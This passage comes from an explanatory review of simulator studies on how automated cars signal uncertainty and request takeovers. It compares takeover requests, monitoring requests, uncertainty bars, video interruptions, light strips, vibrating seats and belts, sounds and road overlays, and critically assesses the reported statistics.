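TORAC had mixed results on safety. When drivers had to act, they left a longer gap with TORAC than with the basic display, which had no alarm, but they left a shorter one when the ACC could cope. Drivers would be likely to leave a shorter gap if they let the ACC do the braking, and this need not be dangerous as long as they are right about what the ACC can do.

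The safety benefit of STTORAC also depended on driving experience. Experienced drivers kept a longer minimum gap with it than with either of the other displays. Novices did not keep a significantly longer gap, but they took fewer long looks at the touchscreen. He et al. suggest that experienced drivers understood the diagram faster.

### Why drivers waited for the request

The bars and the cues conveyed different information. For example, a driver travelling at 80.5 km/h (22.4 metres per second) on the rural road, at the ACC's fixed headway of 2 seconds, is 45 metres behind the next car. The ACC needs 85 metres to stop when braking at 0.3 g.

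- If the car in front brakes at 0.6 g, it stops in 42.5 metres. The ACC needs a gap of 85 − 42.5 = 42.5 metres and just has enough.
- If the car in front brakes at 0.8 g, it stops in 32 metres. The ACC needs a gap of 85 − 32 = 53 metres, and the driver has to step in.

By this calculation, which ignores any delay in the ACC's response, the driver sees two green bars. The bars do not change when the tractor comes into view and the first cars in the chain brake, because the gap to the car directly ahead is still the same. They show how much braking the ACC could handle, but not that hard braking has become likely.

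A driver with TORAC also had little reason to look for the tractor, because the takeover request never failed. The experimenters had asked everyone to put safety first, use the automation as much as possible and take over only when necessary, and they offered 8 Canadian dollars as an incentive to work on the touchscreen task. Waiting for the beeps was a sensible way to follow those instructions. Some drivers with TORAC got ready before the request but acted only after it. He and colleagues infer that these drivers may have noticed the conflict and left the decision to the car. The same habit could cause a crash on a real road, where the request will sometimes fail to come.

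No group had only the bars or only the request, so the experiment cannot show which made drivers wait. Seppelt and Lee's triangle, which showed the limits of ACC without a takeover request, led drivers to brake sooner. This suggests that the request encouraged waiting more than the capability information did, though Seppelt and Lee's drivers were also steering.

Drivers with STTORAC had the same bars and request but waited less. They looked at the cues no earlier or longer than drivers with the basic display but prepared more often, so the diagram may have helped them understand what they saw. The diagram may also have worked as an alert. An earlier traffic display had appeared only when there was something to anticipate, and He and colleagues kept theirs on all the time so that drivers would not simply react to its appearance. But the diagram showed only vehicles relevant to a conflict,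 so a new vehicle on it was still a sign of a conflict.

Drivers found the car more satisfying with TORAC than with the traffic display, STTORAC (p = 0.03). The paper reports a difference of 2.11 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but this is probably a misprint, because a difference of 0.78 between TORAC and the basic display gave a much stronger statistical result in groups of the same size.

Hopkins found that drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when there were visible cues outside the car that the automation might fail.

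### A frown or a hazard sign

In a pilot study with 10 drivers, Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016, *Towards Trustworthy Automation*) separated the two kinds of information more clearly. They distinguish internal awareness, the car's confidence that it can handle the situation, from external awareness, what it has detected around it. Drivers watched videos on a tablet while the car drove itself, much as at Level 3, and took over at the end of a 5-second countdown. Some takeovers had no visible reason, while others happened because of an obstacle such as roadworks or because another car was behaving unpredictably.

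Each driver tried five displays:

- the countdown and its beeps alone
- the countdown with a smiling, neutral or frowning face that showed the car's confidence
- the countdown with a general hazard sign, placed roughly where the problem was
- the countdown with a specific sign, for example for roadworks
- the countdown with both the specific sign and the face.

Drivers found the reason for the handover fastest with the specific sign, closely followed by the general sign and the combined display. When another car was behaving unpredictably, they used the brake and accelerator more with the face alone than with any other display. Rezvani and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty harmed drivers' experience and performance, but in their overall ranking the face comes above the countdown alone. They report no significance tests for these comparisons, and with 10 drivers the order of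 five displays could easily be due to chance.

The face may have helped so little because its frown meant that the car could not cope and had to hand over, which drivers already knew from the countdown. The hazard signs showed them where to look. Drivers also reported seeing the large general sign out of the corner of their eye before the first beep, so part of its advantage came from earlier notice.

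### A request to look up before anything has gone wrong

A car can also ask the driver to look at the road when it approaches a place where trouble is likely. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, call this a monitoring request. It turns a Level 3 drive into a Level 2 drive for a few seconds. The car needs only a map and its position to issue the request, so it doesn't depend on how well the car can estimate the reliability of its sensors.

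Lu and colleagues tested requests to look at the road with 41 participants and analysed data from 38. The participants played games on a tablet while the simulated car drove through a town at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, they heard a gong and the words "Please monitor". Nothing happened at three of the five crossings. At the other two, pedestrians stepped out from behind a truck or a bus stop 7 seconds after the monitoring request, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment, 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In a second drive, the same participants got only the takeover request.

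| Measure | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Hand on the wheel | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| Start of braking after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |

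Braking 0.44 seconds sooner at 50 km/h stops the car about 6 metres earlier. Participants braked at only 1 of the 114 crossings without pedestrians, so the monitoring request rarely made them brake needlessly. Between crossings, they looked at the road 18% of the time in one drive and 16% in the other, but the difference was not significant. Kunze's heartbeat display, by contrast, drew drivers away from their task even in clear conditions. Participants also trusted the car more with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred it.

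As with the Iowa confidence bar, the comparison varies both the type of signal and the amount of notice, here 12 seconds versus 5. But issuing a takeover request 12 seconds ahead would have meant handing over control at all five crossings, three times unnecessarily, because the car could not yet predict whether anyone would cross.

### When nothing follows the request

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, studied videos of the drives with monitoring requests. Every driver looked up, after 0.7 seconds on average, but drivers were less consistent in preparing their hands and feet. Among drivers whose first two requests had not led to a takeover, three of six moved their hands into a better position at the third request, and none of four moved a foot. Among drivers whose first two requests had both led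 to a takeover, all three prepared their hands and all four prepared a foot.

These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after an earlier one proved unnecessary. Some drivers went back to their game before the car had passed the crossing. Preparation seemed to help, but cautious drivers may both prepare more and react faster. Drivers with a foot over the brake at the second takeover braked after 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for those whose feet were far from the pedals.

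Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers kept responding to unnecessary alarms if they could understand the reason for them. A zebra crossing is an obvious reason to look up, but a drop in the car's confidence on an empty road is harder to understand, so drivers might tire of alerts about it sooner.

In a final drive, Lu and colleagues left out the takeover request at a crossing with pedestrians, to simulate the sensors missing them. Thirty-five of the 38 drivers avoided a collision, although on average they braked later and harder than when they received a takeover request. The other three were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel when they hit the pedestrians, and said afterwards that they had been relying on a takeover request. A monitoring request can therefore protect most drivers when the system fails without detecting the failure, whereas a confidence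 bar would stay full. But some drivers, like those with TORAC, will still wait for an instruction to act as they watch a hazard develop.

### Leaving the decision to the driver

In *Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation*, Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues (2015) tested 30 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car at the University of Leeds. When the automation was "uncertain", a steering-wheel symbol flashed yellow and a beep sounded. There were no takeover requests, so the drivers had to watch the road and decide for themselves whether to intervene. Before each alert, artificial fog partly or completely hid the road for 90 seconds to imitate inattention, and it cleared as the alert began. Three seconds later, the car ahead sped up, changed lane or, in two of seven events, braked hard.

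Drivers took over in all 60 cases of hard braking, but in only 29 of the 120 harmless cases that Louw and colleagues list. They could evidently tell the two apart, but usually not until the car ahead braked. Only 8 of the 60 takeovers came before the braking. Of the 60 cases, 13 ended in a collision, compared with 4 of 60 when the same people drove manually. The flashing symbol did not indicate that the car ahead was the problem, and most alerts were not followed by any danger, so waiting was a reasonable response. A separate collision alarm, which sounded when the time to collision fell below 2 seconds, may also have prompted some of the takeovers.

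The comparison with manual driving puts the automation at a disadvantage, because fog never hid the road in the manual drives. Every driver of the automated car received the uncertainty alert, so the experiment cannot show whether the alert helped or hurt.

Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017), in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, used the same kind of alert with 75 drivers, divided into five groups with different views of the road and different secondary tasks. The first time the car ahead braked, 19 drivers hit it, including 5 of the 15 who had a clear view throughout and no secondary task.

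In the first two seconds after the alert, the drivers who crashed directed about half of their fixations at the centre of the road, compared with 71% in the first second and 84% in the second for the other drivers. In the third second, the figure for those who crashed rose to 97%. Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers were surprised or trusted the car too much, but they may instead have been looking around for the reason for the alert.

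Only 4 of the 75 drivers crashed the second time the car ahead braked. By then they had learned what the alert could mean. Few drivers crashed in Lu's final drive either, and they had a similar advantage because they had already encountered pedestrians at four crossings.

Louw and colleagues recommend that a car direct the driver's attention to the cause of a problem at least 6 seconds before a possible crash, but they did not test such guidance. Their alert came about 6 seconds before a possible crash without showing the cause, and it was not enough for a quarter of the drivers the first time.

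## An uncertainty bar beside a video on the head-up display

A monitoring request relies on drivers to put the tablet aside, but a car that shows the entertainment on its own display can remove the picture when the situation becomes uncertain. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) compared such interruptions with a continuous uncertainty bar. The 215 participants, aged 20 to 76, watched videos on a head-up display while a conditionally automated car (Level 3) drove them through a city in a high-fidelity simulator at Queensland University of Technology in Australia.

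The data in the 2024 paper are older than its date suggests, because *Eye-Gaze Analysis of HUD Interventions for Conditional Automation to Increase Situation Awareness* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2021) had already described the designs and the simulator test. Two of the 2024 paper's seven authors worked for Seeing Machines, which supplied the eye tracker.

### Four groups and one recorded drive

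The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups:

- Video only (55 people): no aid of any kind.
- Bar (52 people): a wing-shaped set of bars beside the video grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose.
- Interruptions (54 people): when uncertainty was high, the words "check environment" replaced the picture. The sound continued, and the picture came back by itself.
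- Bar and interruptions (54 people).

The designs follow McFarlane's 2002 classification of interruptions. The bar alone is "negotiated", since the driver decides whether to stop watching the video. The interruption alone is "immediate" and comes without notice. When the two are combined, the growing bar warns the driver before the interruption.

The team filmed a 14-minute drive from the inner city along a highway to the suburbs, then replayed it on the simulator's screens while the steering wheel turned as it had on the road. Every participant therefore saw the same traffic at the same points in the drive, but could not change the car's path. Near the end, a pedestrian seemed about to cross without looking at the car.

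The uncertainty values came from eighteen experts rather than from driving software. The experts watched the recording and rated it continuously with a mouse wheel, from stable to unstable. Eight of them judged how hard the scene would be for a machine to perceive or act on, and the others judged the traffic itself or the decisions a human would face. The bar showed their average rating, and the interruptions came whenever that average passed a fixed threshold. So drivers saw something close to an expert opinion of how difficult the traffic was, which a real car may not be able to match.

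Since nobody can get hurt in a simulator, the researchers gave participants another reason to look outside. Participants had to press a button whenever they saw a green sign with a white X, which the researchers had edited into the footage. They also had to remember what they could of 13 one-minute documentaries for a quiz afterwards. If the two tasks conflicted, they had to prioritize the signs.

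### How a gaze heatmap works

An eye tracker recorded where each participant was looking 30 times a second. To make a heatmap of one frame, the software places a small smooth hill at every point where someone in the group was looking, and adds the hills up:

density at (*x*, *y*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × [*K*(*x* − *x*₁, *y* − *y*₁) + … + *K*(*x* − *xₙ*, *y* − *yₙ*)]

Here *n* is the number of people, (*x*₁, *y*₁) is the point where the first person was looking, and *K* is the shape of the hill. Hot colours show high densities. The width of the hill affects where the hot spots appear. If half of a group looks at the video and half at a car 8 degrees to the right, hills with a standard deviation of 2 degrees produce two hot spots, but hills with a standard deviation of 5 degrees merge into one, centred midway between the video and the car, where nobody was looking.

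A heatmap can show how quickly a group's gaze moves to a hazard, which total viewing times cannot, but it does not show what any one driver did. If a frame has heat on both the road and the video, all the drivers may be alternating between the two, or half may never look away from the video. Only the movement of the heat from frame to frame can suggest which is happening.

The head-up display video was overlaid on the driving footage at the same distance from the eye and was 70% opaque, so participants could see lane markings through it. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether a participant was watching the documentary or looking through it at the road.

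The heatmaps also needed interpreting. The first author watched the combined video repeatedly in slow motion, noted differences between the groups and sorted them into themes in consultation with the team. He could see which design each group had, and the paper reports no check by an independent viewer, so the themes are best read as observations to be tested.

### Interruptions cut viewing, even between interruptions

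Gerber and colleagues report gaze times only for the video, not for the road or the bar. The last column below is the difference between the two published averages.

| Group | Seconds looking at the video display, whole drive | While uncertainty was low or medium | While uncertainty was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473.3 | 429.6 | 43.7 |
| Bar | 511.8 | 465.4 | 46.4 |
| Interruptions | 376.5 | 351.7 | 24.8 |
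| Bar and interruptions | 354.5 | 331.7 | 22.8 |

These totals are about 56%, 61%, 45% and 42% of the 14-minute drive. The reduction from video only was significant both for interruptions alone (p = 0.019) and for interruptions with the bar (p = 0.002).

About four fifths of the reduction in viewing came while the video was playing for everyone. If the video-only group watched at a steady rate, the uncertain stretches lasted less than a minute and a half in total. Interruptions alone reduced viewing by 97 seconds, which is probably longer than the interruptions lasted, so the drivers must also have looked away by choice.

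The heatmaps show that drivers in both interruption groups kept looking up at the road in a shared rhythm after the video reappeared, most visibly on the highway, where interruptions were rare. Gerber and colleagues call these looks "echoes" and saw none in the other two groups. Because the heat moved back and forth between road and video, many of the same people were probably alternating between the two.

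The interruption may have reminded drivers of their duty to stay ready, as the researchers propose. It may also have made them lose track of the film's plot, leaving them less reason to keep watching. The words "check environment" could also have worked without any interruption. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, every driver looked up when a voice asked them to monitor, even though their games stayed on. A group that saw the message beside a running video would have made it possible to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of losing the picture.

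### Did the bar make things worse?

According to the abstract, the bar had "negative effects" when used without interruptions. The paper concludes that such a display might lead drivers to look at the road less and misjudge the situation. In the heatmaps, drivers with the bar kept their gaze more tightly on the video, especially when uncertainty was high. They looked at vehicles, signs and bends later than the other drivers did, and were clearly late in looking at the pedestrian.

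The viewing times provide little support for this. The bar group watched the video for 39 seconds longer than the video-only group, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64, 95% confidence interval from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more). The paper also reports no measure of how drivers judged the situation, so "misjudgment" is an inference from where they looked.

Gerber and colleagues also argue that drivers ignore the bar when it appears alone, but that it becomes a useful early warning when combined with interruptions. In the heatmaps, the group given both the bar and interruptions looked up sooner when an interruption came and tended to keep watching the pedestrian when the video returned, whereas the group given only interruptions more often glanced back at the video. However, adding the bar to interruptions reduced total viewing time by only 22 seconds (p = 0.90). Without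 interruptions, the bar increased viewing time by 39 seconds. A test calculated from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the roughly 60-second difference between these two effects, so chance could easily explain it.

If the bar did keep drivers looking at the video for longer, its position is one possible reason. Drivers could see the bar change without looking away from the video. Kunze's heartbeat, which did lead drivers to look at the road more in fog, required them to look away from the tablet. The position could also have distorted the measurement, because the bars were next to the video and a tracking error of a degree or two could record a glance at the bar as a glance at the video. Such errors could explain the extra 39 seconds over 14 minutes, which is just under 3 seconds a minute, about as long as Kunze's drivers looked at the heartbeat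 in clear conditions.

All the groups watched the same documentaries, so the films' appeal cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. It could explain why the bar had less effect than the heartbeat. Kunze's letter search was dull, whereas a viewer who looks away from a film misses part of it. Gerber and colleagues suggest that deciding when to stop an enjoyable activity is itself a burden, and that the interruptions spared drivers that decision. Repeating the experiment with a boring video would test this.

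Drivers may also have used the bar as a substitute for looking outside. If so, they should have watched more of the video when the bar was green and less when it was red. The bar group did watch 36 seconds more at low and medium uncertainty, but the difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.63). When uncertainty was high, they watched about as much as drivers without the bar. The results would have been much the same if drivers had ignored the bar.

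Drivers could reasonably have ignored the bar. The paper describes no takeover during the drive, so a red bar apparently never led to anything they had to do. Helldin's drivers, who responded faster with a scale, did have to take over. In Gerber's experiment, the interruptions removed the picture whether or not drivers believed that trouble was coming.

### Would drivers put up with it?

Participants rated the whole automated driving system on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The median score was 55.7 in the video-only and interruptions-only groups and 56.4 in the two groups with the bar, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.67). The quiz results did not differ significantly either (p = 0.14). The median number of wrong answers out of 13 was one in the video-only group and two in each of the other groups. The sound continued during the interruptions,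 so drivers could still follow the narration.

Gerber and colleagues conclude from this that designers should not be afraid to interrupt entertainment. The ratings are a weak basis for predicting what people would accept in their own cars. Each participant tried only one design, for about 15 minutes, with short films they had not chosen. Participants rated the system as a whole, and those who had never used it without interruptions could not say how much the interruptions detracted from it. The group sizes also contain an error. The usability analysis lists 54 drivers with only the bar, but the researchers had assigned 52.

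Blanking the video also has a practical drawback, because a car can blank only a screen it controls. A driver whose film keeps disappearing could pick up a phone instead, which would probably be worse. CARRS-Q's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a leaflet from the university's road safety research centre, reports that people chose to interrupt a video more often when it was on a head-up display than when they held it in their hands. Switching between the video and the road was also quicker and took less effort with the head-up display.

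### Looking up is not taking over

The interruptions reduced the time drivers spent looking at the video by about 100 seconds, but there is no evidence yet that they made anyone safer. Participants in the interruption groups did not notice significantly more of the green signs or respond to them faster. (The paper gives the same test result for both measures, so one is probably a copying error.) Gerber and colleagues added the signs to compete for attention and do not treat them as a measure of situation awareness, but they were the only test of what participants noticed outside.

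A recorded drive also could not show whether the drivers who looked up sooner would have braked or steered sooner. In Iowa, blanking the tablet made drivers look up faster but take over more slowly, though Gerber's participants had practised with the interruptions and might have been less confused. Gerber and colleagues left takeover performance to later research, and no takeover results for their designs appear to have been published by October 2026. In a separate experiment with 46 participants, some of the same researchers had found that people took over faster when they watched on a head-up display than on a phone, but that experiment did not test uncertainty bars or interruptions.

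*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a newer simulator study, also found that the effect of an interruption can outlast it. After repeated takeover requests, drivers paid less attention to a tablet during automated driving. The requests also increased workload, but they required drivers to take control, which demands far more than looking up from a film. The study cites earlier work in which takeover requests disrupted drivers less, and led to better takeovers, when they came at a natural break in the task. A car could perhaps wait until a documentary ended to alert the driver to a motorway exit, but not to a pedestrian approaching the kerb.

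Drivers may not need a forced interruption when they can predict when they will have to take over. Wandtner, in a doctoral thesis based on four simulator studies of highly automated driving, found that drivers avoided starting a secondary task shortly before a predictable takeover.

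## Confidence shown by light, sound, vibration and road overlays

A gentler alternative to interrupting a driver's video is to show the car's confidence through a sense the driver is not using. A driver reading a tablet has little central vision to spare, but can still feel a vibration in the seat, hear a sound (unless the tablet is playing one) and notice a change at the edge of the visual field, especially movement. If such a signal works, the driver can follow the car's confidence without glancing at an instrument.

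*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes the drawbacks of sound, vibration and visual signals. Sound reaches distracted drivers well, but it easily annoys people and competes with the radio and the navigation system. Vibration also reaches distracted drivers, but it feels urgent even when weak, and it can convey only a few different messages. A picture can convey far more, and drivers can read it when they choose, but they can overlook it.

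### Lights that point at the hazard

The 37 drivers in van den Beukel's simulator experiment, aged 20 to 64, used a Level 2 system that steered and kept its distance in heavy motorway traffic at up to 50 km/h. They could read news or choose music on a tablet whenever they thought the traffic allowed it. Each driver tried three displays:

- Sound only: a beep asked for attention, and a louder rattle asked the driver to take over.
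- Icons: the same sounds, plus a picture behind the steering wheel that showed the state of the system and what needed attention.
- Lights: the same sounds, plus lights along the edges of the windscreen and side windows. A yellow light appeared on the side that needed attention. A red light meant that the driver had to take over, and the front of the seat cushion vibrated twice at the same time.

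The lights flagged events, such as a car merging, but did not show how sure the automation was, so they were not strictly a confidence display. A blue light around the steering wheel stayed on throughout, but it showed only that the system was active and working. The experiment is still a useful test of whether a light at the edge of vision gets more attention than an icon.

| Measure | Sound only | Icons | Lights |
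|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a silent alert about merging traffic | not tested | 9 of 22 | 19 of 23 |
| Took back control after the car ahead left the lane | 9 of 23 | 14 of 25 | 11 of 20 |
| Average time to take back control | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |
| Collisions in emergencies | 7 of 48 | 6 of 47 | 10 of 49 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
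| Drivers who preferred it | 6 | 9 | 19 |

Drivers noticed the light about twice as often as the icon (p = 0.004), but a driver who noticed the light had not necessarily seen the merging car. The icons were also a weak comparison because the steering wheel hid them from some drivers, and 13 complained about it.

The experimenters also froze the simulation to test situation awareness. Where traffic was joining and leaving the motorway, drivers with the lights had perceived more of what mattered than drivers with the icons (one-tailed p = 0.019), though a test of all three displays together was not significant (p = 0.13). When traffic speed hovered around the system's limit, 39% of drivers with the lights understood the reason for the alert, compared with 16% with the icons (one-tailed p = 0.052). When a car overtook on the wrong side, at least 92% of drivers with each display noticed it.

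In emergencies, the lights did not help. Drivers had the most collisions when warned by the lights, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the red light, the rattle and the vibration together startled people. Five drivers said the strongest warning frightened them when it used the lights, compared with two when it used the icons and one when it used sound alone. Twenty-eight drivers praised the way the lights drew attention and 21 criticised it, including 17 who did both.

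The experiment had no eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure whether the lights required fewer glances than the icons. In the ordinary supervision scenes, drivers' ratings of their spare attention did not differ significantly between displays. In emergencies, drivers found the drive more demanding with the lights than with sound alone, and felt they had less spare attention.

Part of the lights' success probably came from showing drivers where to look, as the hazard signs did in Rezvani's pilot study. A car can do this when it has detected a particular vehicle, but if its confidence drops because of fog, there may be no single place to point to.

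### A light strip and a vibrating seat

Kunze designed a display of the car's confidence that drivers could follow without looking at it. A strip of lights on top of the centre console, just above the tablet, stayed dark while uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, the lights came on, spread along the strip, turned red and began to pulse. At the highest level, the seat also vibrated.

Five interface experts had reviewed an earlier version, which also had a light for very low uncertainty. Most of the issues they raised were about what the signals meant. One thought drivers might not remember what the colours stood for. Kunze removed the light for very low uncertainty so that drivers would have one less thing to monitor, and explained the display to participants before they drove.

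Twenty-four drivers, averaging 27 years old, then used a simulated Level 3 car. Each drove for 20 minutes with the light strip and seat, and 20 minutes with the heartbeat from Kunze's earlier experiment. As before, each drive included the letter search, one failure and a takeover request 7 seconds ahead.

| Measure | Light strip and seat | Heartbeat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty rose from its lowest level | 2.6 s | 7.8 s | 0.006 |
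| Time spent looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 45% | 32% | 0.002 |
| Time spent looking at the display, highest uncertainty | 1% | 8% | < 0.001 |
| Minimum time to collision | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.020 |
| Takeover time | 1.2 s | 2.0 s | 0.086 |
| Search tasks per minute, lowest uncertainty | 30.9 | 29.9 | not significant |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.3 | < 0.001 |
| Effort, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.2 | < 0.001 |

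The light strip clearly took less visual attention than the heartbeat display. At the highest uncertainty, drivers with the light strip spent 13 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, and about half of that was time they would have spent reading the heartbeat. They also had a wider margin in the takeover. Earlier notice complicates the Iowa results, but here both displays signalled the rise in uncertainty at the same moment, so the light strip's advantage came from being harder to miss.

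Drivers did not complete significantly more of the search task. They had little to gain in clear conditions, because at very low uncertainty they looked at the heartbeat only 2% of the time, or about 1.2 seconds per minute. At 30 tasks per minute, each task took 2 seconds, so they would have solved less than one extra task per minute even if they had never looked at it.

No one drove without a display, so the experiment cannot show whether the light strip led drivers to solve fewer tasks in clear conditions. Kunze's earlier experiment suggested that the heartbeat did. In the later experiment, drivers with the heartbeat solved about five more tasks per minute in clear conditions than those in the earlier one, perhaps because they had two drives in which to practise. Drivers also sometimes glanced at the light strip, and looked at it most at low to moderate uncertainty, when it first lit up.

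Drivers rated their workload much lower with the light strip, but people who try two displays tend to rate each in relation to the other. In the earlier experiment, where each driver used only one display condition, the heartbeat display had not clearly raised mental demand. Still, 20 of the 24 drivers preferred the light strip, which is hard to dismiss. One explained why the heartbeat display needed so much checking: "I wasn't confident that I would notice if a number on the display changed."

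The light strip differed from the heartbeat display in several ways. It was closer to the tablet, used colour and size instead of a number, and came with a vibrating seat. The vibration at the highest level is a discrete warning, like the chime that accompanied the Iowa bar, and may account for much of the wider margin. If so, a car could keep an ordinary dashboard display and add only the vibration. The strip may be harder to see in sunlight than in a laboratory.

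### A belt that conveys a vague position

In *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), 14 drivers wore a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. They drove manually on a simulated two-lane motorway, so they never had to take over from automation. The belt began to vibrate when a collision was less than 9 seconds away, and the vibration grew stronger as the vehicle came closer.

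Fog in a tunnel limited the drivers' view to about 33 metres, and the car's sensors could not determine which lane a more distant vehicle was in. The belt showed this uncertainty by moving the vibration back and forth around the waist once per second, over an area that covered both lanes. When the vehicle came within 33 metres, the vibration stayed in one spot.

The designers could not show an uncertain position by switching on several motors at once, because the vibration would have felt stronger. Stronger vibration already meant that something was closer, so a driver might have mistaken an uncertain signal for an urgent one. A picture can show distance, direction and uncertainty separately, but on a vibrating belt they easily interfere with one another.

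In the fog, drivers rated the belt as more useful (p < 0.001) and more satisfying with the moving signal than without it. They did not rate the moving signal significantly lower than a precise signal on a foggy road where the sensors worked perfectly (p = 0.29), but with only 14 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

The comparison favoured the moving signal, because without it the belt gave no warning until the other vehicle was within 33 metres. A driver at 120 km/h catching up with a car at 80 km/h closes the gap at 11 metres per second, so the moving signal begins 100 metres away, 9 seconds before a collision, while the precise signal begins only 3 seconds before. Drivers may have valued the 6 extra seconds more than the information about uncertainty. The experiment shows that people prefer a vague warning to none, which matters for designers considering whether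 to switch a function off when its sensors become unreliable.

The vibrating belt shifted the demand on drivers' attention to touch. Drivers said they relied heavily on the vibrations in the fog, but on their eyes in a rainy drive, where they could see well. The experimenters tracked drivers' gaze to see whether the belt directed it towards the windscreen or the mirrors. Nobody had a secondary task, so the experiment did not test whether a driver absorbed in a tablet could follow a vibration travelling around the waist.

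Vibration also seems better at warning drivers than reassuring them. *Feeling Uncertain* cites a study by Kunze and colleagues in which people found car seat vibration patterns for rising uncertainty more intuitive than those for falling uncertainty. A vibrating seat could therefore get a driver to look up, but might not show clearly when it is safe to return to the tablet.

### Why sound is hard to leave on

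Drivers would not have to look at a display to follow a continuous sound. Seppelt and Lee tried auditory feedback for adaptive cruise control (Level 1) and found that it worked best when combined with a picture. The main objection to sound is that it is annoying, but the evidence for that comes mostly from short warnings.

The more urgent a signal seems, the more it annoys people, but van den Beukel and colleagues describe research by Baldwin and Lewis (2014) in which how much more depended on which sense the signal used. Changing the colour of a light or the pulse of a vibration added urgency with little extra annoyance. Other research they cite suggests that context also matters, since people find an urgent sound less annoying when it warns of a collision than when it announces an email.

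This is a problem for a continuous sound, because nothing is urgent for most of a drive. A designer could make the sound quiet and pleasant while confidence is high, but drivers might then stop noticing it or fail to hear it over music. Brief sounds are easier to tolerate. In van den Beukel's experiment, 11 drivers liked how the sound-only display drew their attention, and only one complained about it.

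Making a sound more urgent does not always make it more effective. In a simulator study by Baldwin and May (2011), most drivers who heard the word "Danger" at 85 decibels crashed, as did most of those who had no warning. The researchers suspected that the loud warning startled the drivers. A continuous sound that grew this loud as the car's confidence fell could also startle drivers just when they needed to act. Using sound shifts the burden from drivers' vision to their hearing, and these studies do not show how much of that burden people would accept on a long drive.

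### Colours on the road

Drivers can also read a signal without looking away from the road if the car projects it onto the road. In their study of augmented reality displays, Kunze and colleagues drew two overlays on a picture of a motorway. Barriers along the sides of the lane stood for steering, and a row of bars on the road ahead stood for braking and accelerating. They varied 11 properties of the overlays, including colour, size, transparency, blur and flashing speed.

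Forty-six people ranked three versions of each variation by urgency on a computer screen. Half saw the steering overlay and half saw the one for braking and accelerating. Colour, in a sequence from blue through purple to red, produced the most agreement. On a scale where 1 means everyone chose the same order, it scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking and accelerating. People also liked colour most, with average ratings of 83 and 79 out of 100. Transparency had the next highest ratings, at 68 and 59, followed closely by flashing speed.

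Most people chose the opposite order from earlier research on maps for size, lightness, strength of colour and sharpness. Map-makers may use a faint or blurred symbol for uncertain data, but a driver needs to pay more attention when the car is uncertain, so a faint symbol gives the wrong impression. Seppelt and Lee's fading triangle followed the map-makers' logic, which may be another reason it did not help in the rain. However, participants in the overlay study were judging urgency, a word Kunze and colleagues chose because people in a pilot test had struggled with "uncertainty" and "reliability".

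Nobody drove in this study, so it did not measure how much of a driver's attention the display takes up. Participants also saw the three versions side by side, whereas a driver sees one at a time and has to remember what the others look like.

A driver watching the road may still look at the wrong part of it. The green bars in the study by He and colleagues also lay across the road, yet drivers with TORAC paid less attention to the traffic cues. The overlays in *From awareness to intent* (2026) improved takeovers but did not show the car's confidence.

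### A separate signal for each function

The two road overlays were based on the assumption that drivers would benefit from knowing whether the car was unsure about its steering or its speed. Kunze had tested this with 20 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. In one drive, a single dashboard icon turned from blue to red and shook when the car was uncertain. In the other, a steering wheel icon and a distance-keeping icon each did this separately. Participants had no secondary task and had to watch the road, as they would at Level 2.

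The car failed once in each drive, 4 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle ahead. It either did not steer into a bend or did not brake on a straight road. The car issued no takeover request, but the display showed high uncertainty.

The extra detail made no significant difference to the takeovers. In the bend, the minimum time to collision averaged 1.4 seconds with two icons and 1.2 seconds with one. On the straight road, it was 2.3 seconds with either display. With each display, 14 of the 20 drivers used both the steering and the pedals, though some worried that with two icons they might take over only the function that had failed and forget the other.

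Ten drivers preferred two icons, eight preferred one and two were undecided. Those who preferred two mostly said they understood the system better, while many of the others found the detail unnecessary. The experiment measured neither gaze nor workload, so the only evidence that two icons take more attention comes from the interviews, in which some drivers said they were more work to follow.

*Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, the published article on this research by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, with less experienced drivers benefiting most. It also concludes from the interviews that the added workload was a major obstacle to these benefits. Kunze's thesis does not report the finding about experience. Its analysis included experience as a separate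 influence on takeovers, but did not test whether the second icon helped some drivers more than others.

Splitting 20 drivers by experience leaves very few in each group, so the finding needs repeating with a larger sample. It also conflicts with He and colleagues' result for the traffic diagram, which favoured experienced drivers. Kunze recommends letting drivers choose how much detail they see. That would suit drivers' differing preferences, but the detail they choose may not be what helps them in a takeover.

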